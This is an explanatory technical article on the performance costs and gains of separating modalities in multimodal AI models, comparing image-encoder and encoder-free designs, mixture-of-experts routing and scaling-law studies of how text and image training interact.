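# Performance costs and gains of separating modalities in multimodal AI models

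## What separate and shared mean in a multimodal model

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, most often text together with images, and sometimes sound or video. Almost all current multimodal models build on the transformer, the network design behind large language models, and developers must decide how much of that network the modalities share. In some designs, a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) processes everything. In others, each modality has its own model, and the models exchange text.

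Separate parts may make it easier to study what a model does with an image. But if they also made the model weaker or more expensive to train, developers would have a reason to avoid them. It therefore matters how large these drawbacks are and which kind of separation causes them.

### How a transformer processes text and images

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two steps. The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token, compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values and adds the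 result to the token's vector. The second step, the feed-forward layer (FFN), processes each token on its own.

After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Images have to become vectors too, usually by being cut into square patches. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each patch becomes one image token. At 448 by 448 pixels, the same image takes 1,024 tokens. In the paper's models, text tokens attend only to earlier tokens, while the tokens of one image attend to one another in both directions. The loss covers only text tokens, so the model learns to process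 an image only as far as that helps it predict the words that follow.

Designs differ in what happens to a patch before it reaches the main transformer. An encoder-free model only multiplies the patch's pixel values by a matrix and passes the result on. An encoder-based model first runs the patches through a separate network, the image encoder, which is usually a transformer itself. The encoder in the Brown study has 27 layers and 0.4 billion weights, and a thin projection layer fits its output to the main transformer. Many developers use an encoder that someone else has trained. Google trained SigLIP 2, a common choice, on 40 billion image-text samples.

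A mixture of experts (MoE) changes the feed-forward step. The block stores many feed-forward layers, called experts, and a small trained component, the router, scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores then process that token. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, write the output for a token vector h as

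h + Σ mᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is an expert, gᵢ its score from the router, and mᵢ is 1 for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest. The idea goes back to 1991. Its attraction is that a model can store far more weights than it uses on any one token. The models that Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained for *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* have 256 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8, plus one expert that every token uses. The largest of them holds 44 billion weights and applies 2.4 billion to a token. Engineers call the first figure total parameters and the second active parameters. In commercial models the two can lie much further apart: Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters out of a trillion.

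### Degrees of separation

A text-only pipeline separates modalities the most. One model describes an image or transcribes a recording, and a second model receives only that text. The two models share no weights, training or internal vectors, and the second has no access to anything the text leaves out.

When developers join an image encoder to a language model, the encoder passes on vectors, often hundreds per image, which can hold detail that no caption would mention. Image processing is separate only up to this connection, after which image and text tokens pass through the same blocks. Brown and colleagues call the first layer in which the two kinds of token can interact the fusion boundary. They also distinguish three properties of an ordinary pretrained encoder: it brings visual knowledge from its earlier training, it adds weights that only image tokens use, and it does its work before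 the fusion boundary. These properties can occur separately. An encoder that starts from random weights and trains together with the language model lacks the earlier knowledge but has the other two properties, and an encoder-free model has none of the three.

Separate weights can also sit inside one transformer. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, give text tokens one FFN in each block and image tokens another, and let all tokens share the attention weights. A Mixture-of-Transformers (MoT) also separates the attention and normalisation weights, so that the modalities meet only when tokens attend to one another. The Brown study includes a milder variant, which keeps the shared FFN for every token and adds an extra branch for image tokens:

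h′ = h + F(N(h)) + m ΔF(N(h))

Here N is a normalisation step, F is the shared layer and ΔF is the image-only branch. The value of m is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. Without ΔF, this is an ordinary shared layer. If image tokens skipped F and used only ΔF, the layer would be a modality-specific FFN.

When a model learns how to route tokens to experts, no rule keeps the modalities apart. The router may send most image tokens to a few experts or mix them with text, and researchers have to measure which it does. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls this learned routing modality-agnostic. It calls routing modality-aware when a preset rule assigns tokens by modality, such as one group of experts for images and another for text. The preset rule returns to separate weights for each modality, but with several experts per modality.

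A fully shared model sends every token through the same weights, apart from the thin layer that turns patches or words into vectors. Shared weights can still process different tokens differently. Chen and colleagues found that image tokens moved away from their starting vectors at much earlier layers in their encoder-free models than in their encoder-based ones, while text tokens changed in nearly the same way in both. The early layers of the encoder-free models did roughly the job of an encoder.

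Real models often combine these designs. Zheng and colleagues list several that place a separate image encoder in front of a language model with learned experts, including DeepSeek-VL2 and Kimi K2.5. Tong and colleagues' default model has both an image encoder and modality-specific FFNs.

Separating modalities gives an inspector access to specific parts of the system. In a pipeline, a person can read everything that one model passes to the next. With an encoder, everything the language model receives from the image crosses one known connection, where an inspector can record or replace the vectors. An inspector can also switch off image-only weights and see what changes. In the additive design above, an input without images gives exactly the result that the shared layers would give alone, since m is zero throughout. A fully shared model has no such built-in separation. Having access to a part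 is not the same as understanding it, and how much that access helps in practice has to be tested separately.

### Early and late fusion

Papers on multimodal models often sort designs into "early fusion" and "late fusion". Some use these labels to describe when in training the modalities are first combined. Others use them to describe where in the network the modalities are combined, and so whether the model has a separate encoder.

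Shukor and colleagues use "early fusion" and "late fusion" to describe architecture. They train both kinds of model from scratch on text and images together, but only the late-fusion models have an image encoder. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) uses "late or mid-fusion" for a pretrained encoder that feeds a pretrained language model, so the label also describes how the parts were trained. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses "fusion point" for the moment when image data join a text training run, whereas the fusion boundary of Brown and colleagues is a depth in the network.

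Adding a third label does not help much. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "late" only for pretrained encoders attached to a frozen language model, "mid-fusion" for encoders that feed a jointly trained backbone, and "early" for models without independent encoders. It also notes that Meta's Llama 4 has an image encoder. Zheng and colleagues describe the model as early text-vision fusion, but it would count as late under the definition used by Shukor and colleagues.

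The confusion goes away once the two questions have separate answers. Every combination exists:

| | Text and images together from the first step | Images added to a language model trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image encoder | Late-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B |
| No separate encoder | Early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues | An encoder-free run of Brown and colleagues that starts from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model |

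A model in the top left cell has a separate encoder but learns from text and images jointly from the start. The usual terms make this combination easy to overlook. According to Brown and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 trained its image encoder from scratch together with the main transformer.

Parts of the same model can also have different training histories. Tong and colleagues jointly pretrain their main transformer on text and images from random weights, but the image encoder in front of it is a pretrained SigLIP 2 whose weights they freeze. Comparing this model with an encoder-free one would change both the architecture and the amount of earlier training, so the result could not be attributed to either alone.

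### The capability tax

To say what separation costs, one needs a common unit, and training compute is the usual one. Researchers count it in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Suppose that a separated design and a shared design both reach a certain loss on the same test data. The capability tax is the extra compute that the separated design needed:

T = C_separate / C_shared − 1

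In an invented example, the shared model reaches the target loss after 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the separated one after 1.2 × 10²¹. The tax is then T = 1.2 / 1.0 − 1 = 0.2, or 20%. If the separated model had needed 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the tax would be −10%, which is a saving.

Papers tend to report a related ratio. Chen and colleagues adopt the "efficiency gain" (EG) from Microsoft AI, which divides the compute of a reference system by the compute of a target system at equal loss. Values above 1 favour the target. Their target is the encoder-free model and their reference is the encoder-based one, so the separated design's compute is the numerator and T = EG − 1. At their largest fitted budget, 10²¹ FLOPs, the efficiency gain on text that accompanies images was 0.62. T is therefore −38%, meaning that by their count the encoder-based models reached the same loss with 38% less compute. On pure text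 the efficiency gain was about 0.98, so T was about −2%. If a paper makes the separated design its target, the conversion is T = 1/EG − 1. The invented case would then have an efficiency gain of 0.83, and subtracting 1 would give −17%, which has the wrong sign.

The tax belongs to a particular loss level. Chen and colleagues fit each design's loss L with a curve of the form

L = E + K C^(−γ)

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and K and γ describe how fast the rest shrinks. Solving for the compute that reaches a loss λ gives C = (K / (λ − E))^(1/γ). If two designs have the same γ, the ratio of their compute is the same at every loss, and a single tax describes them. This nearly holds for pure text, where the fitted exponents are 0.0973 and 0.0979. On text that accompanies images they are 0.378 without an encoder and 0.300 with one, so the tax changes as budgets grow and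 a figure quoted without its budget means little.

A small exponent also means that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At a γ of about 0.097, a design whose loss above the floor is 1% higher needs roughly 11% more compute to catch up. Noise in the loss therefore causes much larger noise in the tax.

### Bases of comparison

Papers that compare models at equal compute can count that compute differently. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Shukor and colleagues estimate the FLOPs of an encoder-free model as 6ND, where N is the number of weights in the main transformer and D is the number of tokens. For a model with an encoder, they add six times the encoder's weights times the number of image tokens that pass through it. Chen and colleagues leave the encoder out of their main figures and check in an appendix what happens when they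 include it. Brown and colleagues use the broadest measure, lifetime compute, which sums every training stage that produced the final model, including any earlier training of the encoder.

The same training runs can make a separated model appear to need more or less compute than a shared one, depending on how much of the encoder's compute is counted. In a hypothetical case, the separated model uses 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, of which 0.3 × 10²¹ go into running and updating its encoder. The encoder's earlier training used another 0.3 × 10²¹. The separated model's total is therefore 0.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs without the encoder, 1.2 × 10²¹ with it, and 1.5 × 10²¹ if its earlier training is also included.

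| Compute counted (in 10²¹ FLOPs) | Separated | Shared | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main transformer only | 0.9 | 1.0 | −10% |
| Main transformer and encoder | 1.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| The same, plus the encoder's earlier training | 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% |

All of the rows are valid. A developer who can download a good encoder for free has little reason to count what its maker spent, but a laboratory planning everything from scratch has to count that expense.

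Comparisons between separated and shared models also depend on whether the models have equal active parameters or equal total parameters. The default model of Tong and colleagues stores 2.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion on each token, because a token passes through the FFN of its own modality and skips the other. A fully shared model with the same active parameters has 1.5 billion in total, so the separated model uses about the same compute per token but has about 50% more parameters to learn with. If the shared model is enlarged to 2.3 billion parameters to match the total, every token passes through all of them. Each token then needs about 50% more compute, and on a fixed compute budget the shared model processes about a third fewer tokens. The separated design could well beat the small shared model and lose to the large one.

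In encoder-based models, the number of active parameters differs between images and text. With a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder in front of a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer, an image patch passes through 2.1 billion weights and a word through 1.7 billion. The encoder adds 24% to the stored weights, but if 30% of the tokens come from images, it adds about 7% to training compute by the simple formula above.

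Equal loss also has a weakness, because it depends on which text the loss covers. Shukor and colleagues average the loss over captions, documents with images in them, and plain text, so a gap of 0.03 that appears only on captions would shrink to 0.01. Models with equal loss may also differ in how much they use the image, because a model can sometimes predict the words of an answer well from the other words. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) tests for this by replacing the image with a plain grey one, or shuffling its patches, and measuring how much the loss rises. Two of the paper's encoder-free training runs, which differed in batch size (the amount of data per training step), reached nearly the same loss, 1.433 and 1.432, but the run with the larger batch depended less on the arrangement of the image for every type of image tested.

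Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but which model ranks higher depends on the benchmark. Brown and colleagues compared a model that had an encoder with an encoder-free model whose main transformer was widened to add as many weights as the encoder contained. Both were trained with the same lifetime compute. On questions about images, the model with the encoder averaged 44.4% and the encoder-free model 38.6%. On text benchmarks, the encoder-free model scored higher, at 51.3% against 49.7%, presumably because text tokens could use the extra weights too. Scores also depend on any training between pretraining and the test. Brown and colleagues train each model for three passes over a set of seven million image questions and instructions, at twice the original resolution, whereas Tong and colleagues make one pass over the same set, so the two studies' averages cannot be compared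 directly.

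## Whether text and images compete when one model learns both

The most complete form of separation is to train one model on text and another on images and never connect them. The two models cannot answer a question about a picture, but they are a useful baseline for judging a joint model. If a joint model of the same size predicts text worse than the text-only model, the two kinds of data interfere, and keeping some weights separate might help. If it predicts text better, training the models separately loses that improvement.

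### Synergy and competition in the training loss

An early formula for these effects comes from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They carried out more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They converted every kind of data, including images and speech, into discrete tokens, which one transformer learned to predict. For a model trained on a single modality j, they use a standard scaling law:

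L(N, Dⱼ) = Eⱼ + Aⱼ / N^αⱼ + Bⱼ / Dⱼ^βⱼ

N is the number of parameters and Dⱼ the number of training tokens. Eⱼ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss due to limited model size and limited data. For a model that takes half its tokens from modality i and half from j, the law becomes

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½ [L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ / N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ

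Half the bracketed expression is the average loss of two separate models with N parameters each. Cᵢⱼ is the synergy term, the most that information common to both modalities can lower the loss. The last two terms represent competition, with the A term covering competition for limited capacity and the B term covering slower learning from limited data. Both shrink as models and datasets grow, while Cᵢⱼ stays the same. Suppose that Cᵢⱼ is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.15 in a small model and 0.06 in a large one. The small joint model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the average for the separate pair, and the large one's is 0.04 lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where synergy and competition balance the competition barrier.

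Training one joint model with N parameters takes about the same compute as training two separate models with N parameters each, because each token passes through N parameters either way. The separate pair stores twice as many weights, so a joint model at the barrier matches the pair's performance with half the storage.

For speech and text, the law predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. The researchers had fitted the law on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, which crossed the barrier. This tested the law directly, but it did not involve images, and it used fewer than two tokens per parameter, far below current practice. The average loss can also improve while one modality gets worse, if the other improves more. In one 2.7-billion-parameter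 run, the loss on speech stopped improving for roughly 15,000 steps. Such pauses became rarer in larger models.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measure each modality's loss separately. They fitted their law to 268 training runs of mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio. In this law, the other modalities change how many parameters and tokens are effectively available to modality m. Leaving out repeated data, the two adjustments are

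N_eff = N exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ)) and D_eff = Dₘ exp(Σ vₖ→ₘ hₖ)

where h is a modality's share of the training tokens and the sum runs over the other modalities k. Negative coefficients mean interference. The fitted c is −0.46 for text and −0.85 for images, and v is −0.558 from images to text and −0.583 from text to images. In a half-and-half mixture, the model would therefore learn text as if it had 79% of its parameters and 76% of its text tokens. For images the figures are 65% and 75%.

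This law has no counterpart to C, so under it, a second modality would neither raise nor lower the loss on the first if capacity and data were unlimited. The law predicted eight of nine losses in three held-out runs to within 2.6%. That accuracy is useful for planning a data mixture, but many measured differences between joint and separate models are smaller than this error.

### Joint and single-modality models at equal compute

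Tong and colleagues made the comparison directly. Starting from random weights kept out the knowledge that a pretrained language model would have brought in. Their models predict text one token at a time and generate images by flow matching, a form of diffusion. During training, the researchers blend an image's vectors z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z₀

During training, t is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model learns to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from noise to image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in 25 steps. The total loss is the text loss plus three times the image loss.

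The results below are for 10²¹ FLOPs. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. DPG-Bench scores how well images match long prompts. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is again better. "Dense" models have no learned experts.

| Measure | Joint model | Single-modality model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, perplexity on web text | 13.3 | 13.6 |
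| Dense, perplexity on in-house notes | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| Dense, DPG-Bench | 0.622 | 0.598 |
| Dense, FID | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| MoE, perplexity on web text | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| MoE, FID | 39.2 | 39.8 |

On web text, the joint dense model's loss is about 0.022 lower than the text-only model's, while the joint MoE's is about 0.025 higher. Separating the modalities would therefore slightly raise text loss in the dense case and slightly lower it in the MoE case. These differences are probably not just noise, since they are close to 1%, and loss varied by less than 0.3% when Khandelwal and colleagues repeated runs with three random seeds. Still, the sign depends on the architecture, which does not suggest strong competition over text. On images, the joint models did slightly better throughout.

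The default dense model has separate FFNs for each modality, so the result is better evidence about sharing attention than about sharing all parameters. The paper also does not specify whether a joint model's 10²¹ FLOPs cover both modalities or only the one it is tested on. If they cover both, the joint model achieved its text score with less text training than the text-only model had.

### Video, captions and the difficulty of the data

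The effect on language performance also depends on what accompanies the images. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues trained a baseline on 520 billion text tokens and compared it with models that received the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without text gave slightly better perplexity on web text than the baseline, while adding images with captions from the web gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures. On the in-house notes, which differ more from the training text, every mixture did worse than text alone, but the mixtures ranked in the same order.

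Tong and colleagues blame the captions' wording for the worse perplexity. They represented samples of each text collection as vectors and measured the distance between the collections' averages. Ordinary web captions were 0.196 from the main training text, captions from the stock-photo company Shutterstock 0.215, and machine-written captions 0.286. The two more distant sets also worsened perplexity more. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three caption sets. Captioned images also require the model to connect words with pictures, which silent video does not. Training on the same captions without the pictures would show how much of the harm comes from the wording.

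Some evidence also points to competition without captions. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, used almost the same model as the earlier study, with the same image encoder and parameter counts. Their text came from the same web collection, and their standard image data were about 350 million captioned Shutterstock pictures. Both studies come from Meta and share an author, so they are not fully independent.

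In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, mostly without captions, and varied only the kind of image. Compared with training on the text alone, perplexity changed as follows:

| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Solid colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

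They conclude that easy tasks in one modality help the other, while difficult tasks compete with it for capacity. The reverse test partly supports this. Every kind of text improved image generation, but the largest gain came from artificial text made of repeated letters.

The evidence for competition is weaker here than the evidence for the benefit. If these runs vary as much between seeds as those of Khandelwal and colleagues, a perplexity around 15 could shift by about 0.12 by chance. Han and colleagues used a single seed, and the harm they found from video or photographs is smaller than that. The gains from solid colours and noise are larger, but they can hardly come from knowledge about the world, since a plain red square contains no information about English. The extra computation does not explain them either, because a control run that processed the second modality but gave its loss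 no weight produced much the same baseline. The gains seem more likely to come from some effect on the course of training, which the experiment does not identify.

### Which abilities help which

Han and colleagues also separated three abilities: predicting text, understanding images (writing text about them) and generating images from text. They held the training data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens for another.

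Adding text to the training improved image understanding in every category the researchers tested. It also improved image generation, even when the model generated images without a prompt, so the gain cannot come only from better understanding of prompts. Training on image understanding helped image generation but slightly worsened text prediction, which they again attribute mainly to the unusual wording of captions. Training on image generation had little effect on image understanding or text prediction.

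These runs became longer as the researchers added data, so they do not show whether the extra compute would have helped more if used on the original task. Two other experiments kept the total number of training tokens fixed. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. All of the mixed models answered image questions better. Han and colleagues used one trillion tokens and varied the share of text, dividing the rest equally between image understanding and image generation. As text rose from 10% to 70%, the average score on image questions rose from 32.7 to 38.1, although the model received only a third as much image data. At 90% text, the score fell to 35.8.

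They then trained two MoE models with 13.5 billion total parameters on two trillion tokens each. The first model's data was 50% text, 25% image understanding and 25% image generation, while the second's was 70% text, 25% image understanding and 5% image generation. The second model scored higher on language tasks (54.3% against 52.9%) and on questions about images (43.1% against 41.4%). It also followed image prompts slightly better, though its loss on image generation was higher.

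Khandelwal and colleagues agree only in part. When they refitted their law separately for the two image tasks, the coefficient from text was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation, so text helps their models describe images but makes them worse at generating them. Han and colleagues found that text helped generation too. The more likely reason for the disagreement is that the models of Khandelwal and colleagues have no feed-forward layers reserved for images, and text and image tokens use the same experts. In a separate test, Han and colleagues found that splitting the feed-forward layers turned competition into mutual benefit. Khandelwal and colleagues also used discrete image tokens, but that alone does not explain the disagreement, because Han and colleagues still found that text helped generation when they tried discrete tokens. The studies used different data and image tokenizers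 as well, so attributing the disagreement to shared layers remains a guess.

Han and colleagues used CLEVR, a system that renders simple scenes of coloured objects, to study what knowledge transfers between understanding and generation. Because the software records what each scene contains, they could remove a concept such as "yellow" from the generation data while keeping it in the captions and questions, or the reverse. They then tested the model on the task whose data lacked the concept and compared it with a model that had never encountered the concept.

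Colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding and generation in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects could not draw them if its generation data contained no yellow objects. Size, spatial relations and the number of objects did transfer from understanding to generation. From generation to understanding, only counting improved, and only slightly. The test used 100 questions per concept, so the standard error is up to five percentage points and the gain on counting is weak evidence of transfer.

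Models that had learned to draw the missing colours and shapes had some knowledge of them that they could not at first use to answer questions. After the researchers restored those colours and shapes to the training data, these models learned to answer questions about them faster than models with no earlier exposure. Their average accuracy during this further training was 0.13 to 0.27 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier practice answering questions about a colour did not speed up learning to draw it. Image generation may therefore contribute more to understanding than ordinary benchmarks show, at least for simple visual features.

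### How much data each modality needs

Text and images can also conflict because they call for different model sizes. Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets and estimated which size gave the lowest loss. They describe the best size and number of tokens as

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

where C is now training compute. For text in their dense models, a was 0.47 and b 0.53, so extra compute should go to parameters and data almost equally. For images, a was 0.37 and b 0.63, which favours data.

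If the best parameter count N grows with compute C as C^a, and the best number of training tokens grows as C^b, then the best number of tokens grows as N^(b/a). That is N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images, so the best ratio of image tokens to text tokens grows as about N^0.57. This ratio rises about 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and about 51-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion. A developer with one large dense model would therefore have to train it on too few image tokens or too many text tokens. With two separate models, the developer could choose a size for each.

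The problem was smaller in their MoE models, where a was 0.41 for text and 0.36 for images. The same calculation gives N^0.34, or about 5 times at 100 billion active parameters and 10 times at a trillion. This weakens the case for separate models, because a joint model with many experts comes closer to suiting both modalities.

The large multiples are sensitive to small changes in the exponents. If the dense exponent a for images were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the increase at a trillion parameters would be about 13 times, not 51. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such asymmetry, estimating both a and b at 0.50 for text and for images. They predicted discrete image tokens and counted all stored parameters, whereas Tong and colleagues used flow matching and counted only active ones. The asymmetry may therefore be specific to one way of modelling images.

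### What small training runs cannot show

Most of these experiments use models with about 1.5 billion active parameters, compared with 35 billion in MAI-Thinking-1. Under both scaling laws, competition for capacity shrinks as models grow, which would make joint training more attractive for frontier models, but neither set of experiments tests images at that scale. Han and colleagues caution that the point at which synergy turns into competition could shift in models with more than a trillion parameters. They also suggest that image generation might begin to help with physical reasoning at that size, although it helped little in their own runs.

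Small models are also too weak to reveal some possible losses in performance. The best model that Han and colleagues trained on two trillion tokens averaged 40.1% on image questions that require knowledge of subjects such as science and mathematics. Two designs could have the same perplexity on web text at this scale but differ in long chains of reasoning or in programming at a much larger scale. Neither Meta study included reinforcement learning, which could widen or close a gap left by pretraining.

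Data supply may matter as much as size. Tong and colleagues had enough fresh web text to train their text-only baselines for the whole run. A laboratory that has already used most of the good text available to it must instead choose between adding images and repeating text, so a small loss from interference might be worth accepting.

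## Models with a separate image encoder against models without one

In the Meta experiments described above, a frozen encoder processed nearly all the images before they reached the joint model. Those results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model needs an encoder.

Two large studies measured how much training compute a developer saves or loses by leaving out the image encoder, and their results for small models were opposite. The main reason appears to be that one study trained its encoders from scratch, while the other used an encoder already trained on billions of images.

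### Encoders that start from random weights

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from random weights on text and images together. The models in their main comparison have about 0.3 to 3.7 billion parameters. The training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing images, and 10% plain text. In the encoder-based models, a 24-layer encoder feeds a 24-layer main transformer. The encoder stays about half as wide as the transformer as the models get larger. The compute figures include the encoder's compute.

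The researchers fitted the previous section's single-modality scaling law to each design. The exponent for model size, α, is 0.301 without an encoder and 0.290 with one. The exponent for data, β, is 0.335 without an encoder and 0.338 with one. The fitted floor, E, is slightly lower with an encoder, at 1.891 against 1.904, but this difference is negligible next to the standard deviation of 0.34 in E when the researchers refitted the law to random resamples of their runs.

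They also traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each compute budget C:

- without an encoder, L ∝ C^(−0.0492)
- with an encoder, L ∝ C^(−0.0494)

Under either scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The difference between the exponents changes the ratio of the two losses by only 0.05% per tenfold increase, so the two designs improve at nearly the same rate.

The encoder-free models had slightly lower loss throughout. Their lead shrank as the models grew, but longer training hardly affected it. The lead was largest when both designs had the same total number of parameters, and somewhat smaller at equal FLOPs. When only the main transformers were the same size, so that the encoder added extra parameters, the encoder-free models did better only if the training data contained many documents that mix text and images.

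Shukor, Fini and colleagues found that the lead persisted at every image resolution they tried, from 112 to 336 pixels a side. In their *Supplementary material*, they also doubled the amount of text and image data the models processed at once, from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which had little effect on the comparison.

In runs of 300 billion tokens on 16 GPUs, encoder-free models also trained faster and used less memory than encoder-based models with the same number of FLOPs. At equal FLOPs, an encoder-based model has more weights to store, and its encoder must process each image before the main transformer can start on it.

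The best encoder-based model for a given compute budget C also has more parameters. Its size grows as roughly C^0.63, compared with C^0.53 for the encoder-free design. Part of the reason is that the encoder processes only image tokens, which were about 54% of the total, so each encoder weight uses about half as much compute as a weight in the main transformer. The difference between the exponents is uncertain, because the size exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.09 in the refits.

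Shukor and colleagues compared the designs on tasks by fine-tuning models of about 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions about images. The encoder-based model averaged 46.8% over five sets of image questions, the encoder-free model 47.6%, and an encoder-free model with learned experts 48.2%. Nearly all of the lead that the encoder-free model without experts had over the encoder-based model came from two sets. It scored 28.1% against 25.8% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, and 52.1% against 50.1% on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge. The two models were within half a point of each other on the other three sets. The 0.8-point difference between their averages is weak evidence that either design is better, because there was only one model per design.

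There is also some evidence that the encoders in this study learned poorly. The researchers tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. An encoder trained from scratch had the lowest loss at one hundredth of the main transformer's rate. Its average loss was 2.655 at both one tenth and one thousandth of the transformer's rate. If an encoder works about as well when its weights barely move, training has probably added little to it. The study is good evidence against an inherent advantage of having a separate encoder, but it does not test the kind of encoder that most developers use.

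### A pretrained encoder against plain patches

Chen and colleagues compared models with and without a separate image encoder. Their encoder-based models start with the pretrained SigLIP 2 and keep training it together with the main transformer. They built both designs at 11 sizes, using mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters. At each size, both designs had the same data, training settings, input pixels and number of image tokens, with each token covering 32 by 32 pixels.

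The encoder-free input layer was adapted from the one in Gemma 4 12B Unified, a recent Google model. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is another large model without an encoder, so the design is already in use outside controlled experiments.

Like Tong and colleagues, the researchers trained models of several sizes at each compute budget to estimate the lowest loss achievable at that budget. They used six budgets and fitted a curve through the resulting estimates for each design. For text that accompanies images, the budgets ranged from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, counting only compute spent on the half of the training data that contained images.

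On pure text, which never passes through the encoder, the two designs performed almost equally well. On text that accompanies images, the encoder-free models performed worse at every compute budget. At the largest budget, their efficiency gain was 0.62, so they needed 1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.6 times as much compute to match the models with an encoder.

The gap was larger in smaller runs. The ratio is about 2.9 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, calculated from the crossing point and exponents of the fitted curves.

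With ten times the compute, the optimal size of the main transformer grows about 3.7 times in the encoder-free design and 2.9 times in the encoder-based one. At equal loss, the encoder-free model uses about 25% more compute per token in its main transformer, presumably because it also has to do the encoder's work. Shukor and colleagues found that encoder-based models need more parameters, but they counted the encoder as part of the model, whereas Chen and colleagues measured only the main transformer.

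The encoder-free loss falls faster with compute, so the fitted curves cross when extrapolated, at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs (80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²²). Beyond that point, the encoder-free design would need less compute to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues estimate that Kimi K2.5, a large model with an encoder, was trained with about 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than a thousand times the compute at the crossing.

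These figures assume that the developer chooses the model size with the lowest loss for the budget. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because it is cheaper to run. This choice hurts encoder-free models more, because they benefit more from extra size. With five times the usual number of tokens, the efficiency gain at the largest budget falls to 0.52, so the encoder-free design needs 1.9 times the compute. The predicted crossing moves to 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, with an interval from 8.4 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²².

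The results behind the average also vary widely by kind of image. On science and mathematics problems, the encoder-free models had almost caught up at the largest budget. If the trends continue, they would catch up next on charts, then considerably later on screenshots of software, text recognition and finally captions. Chen and colleagues attribute this order to how much each task depends on perception. The science problems consist mostly of text, symbols and simple diagrams, so solving them depends largely on language and reasoning. To caption a photograph, a model has to recognise what is in it, which the SigLIP 2 encoder has already learned to do.

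### Why the studies disagree about small models

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Shukor and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder at the start of training | Random weights | Pretrained SigLIP 2 |
| Encoder size | Grows with the main transformer | Fixed at about 0.4 billion parameters |
| Encoder's work in the main compute figures | Counted | Left out |
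| Main transformer | Dense, in the main comparison | Mixture of experts |
| Better design at small scale | Encoder-free, slightly | Encoder-based, clearly |
| Gap as models grow | Shrinks | Shrinks |

The pretrained encoder is the most likely cause, and another experiment by Shukor and colleagues supports this. They started both designs from the same pretrained language model and gave the encoder-based one a pretrained CLIP encoder, an older relative of SigLIP 2. In training runs of up to a trillion tokens, the encoder-free model could match the encoder-based one on plain text and on documents with images, but only with longer training. It stayed behind on captions, which were also the hardest case for Chen and colleagues. Changing the starting point was therefore enough to remove the encoder-free lead within one research group's set-up.

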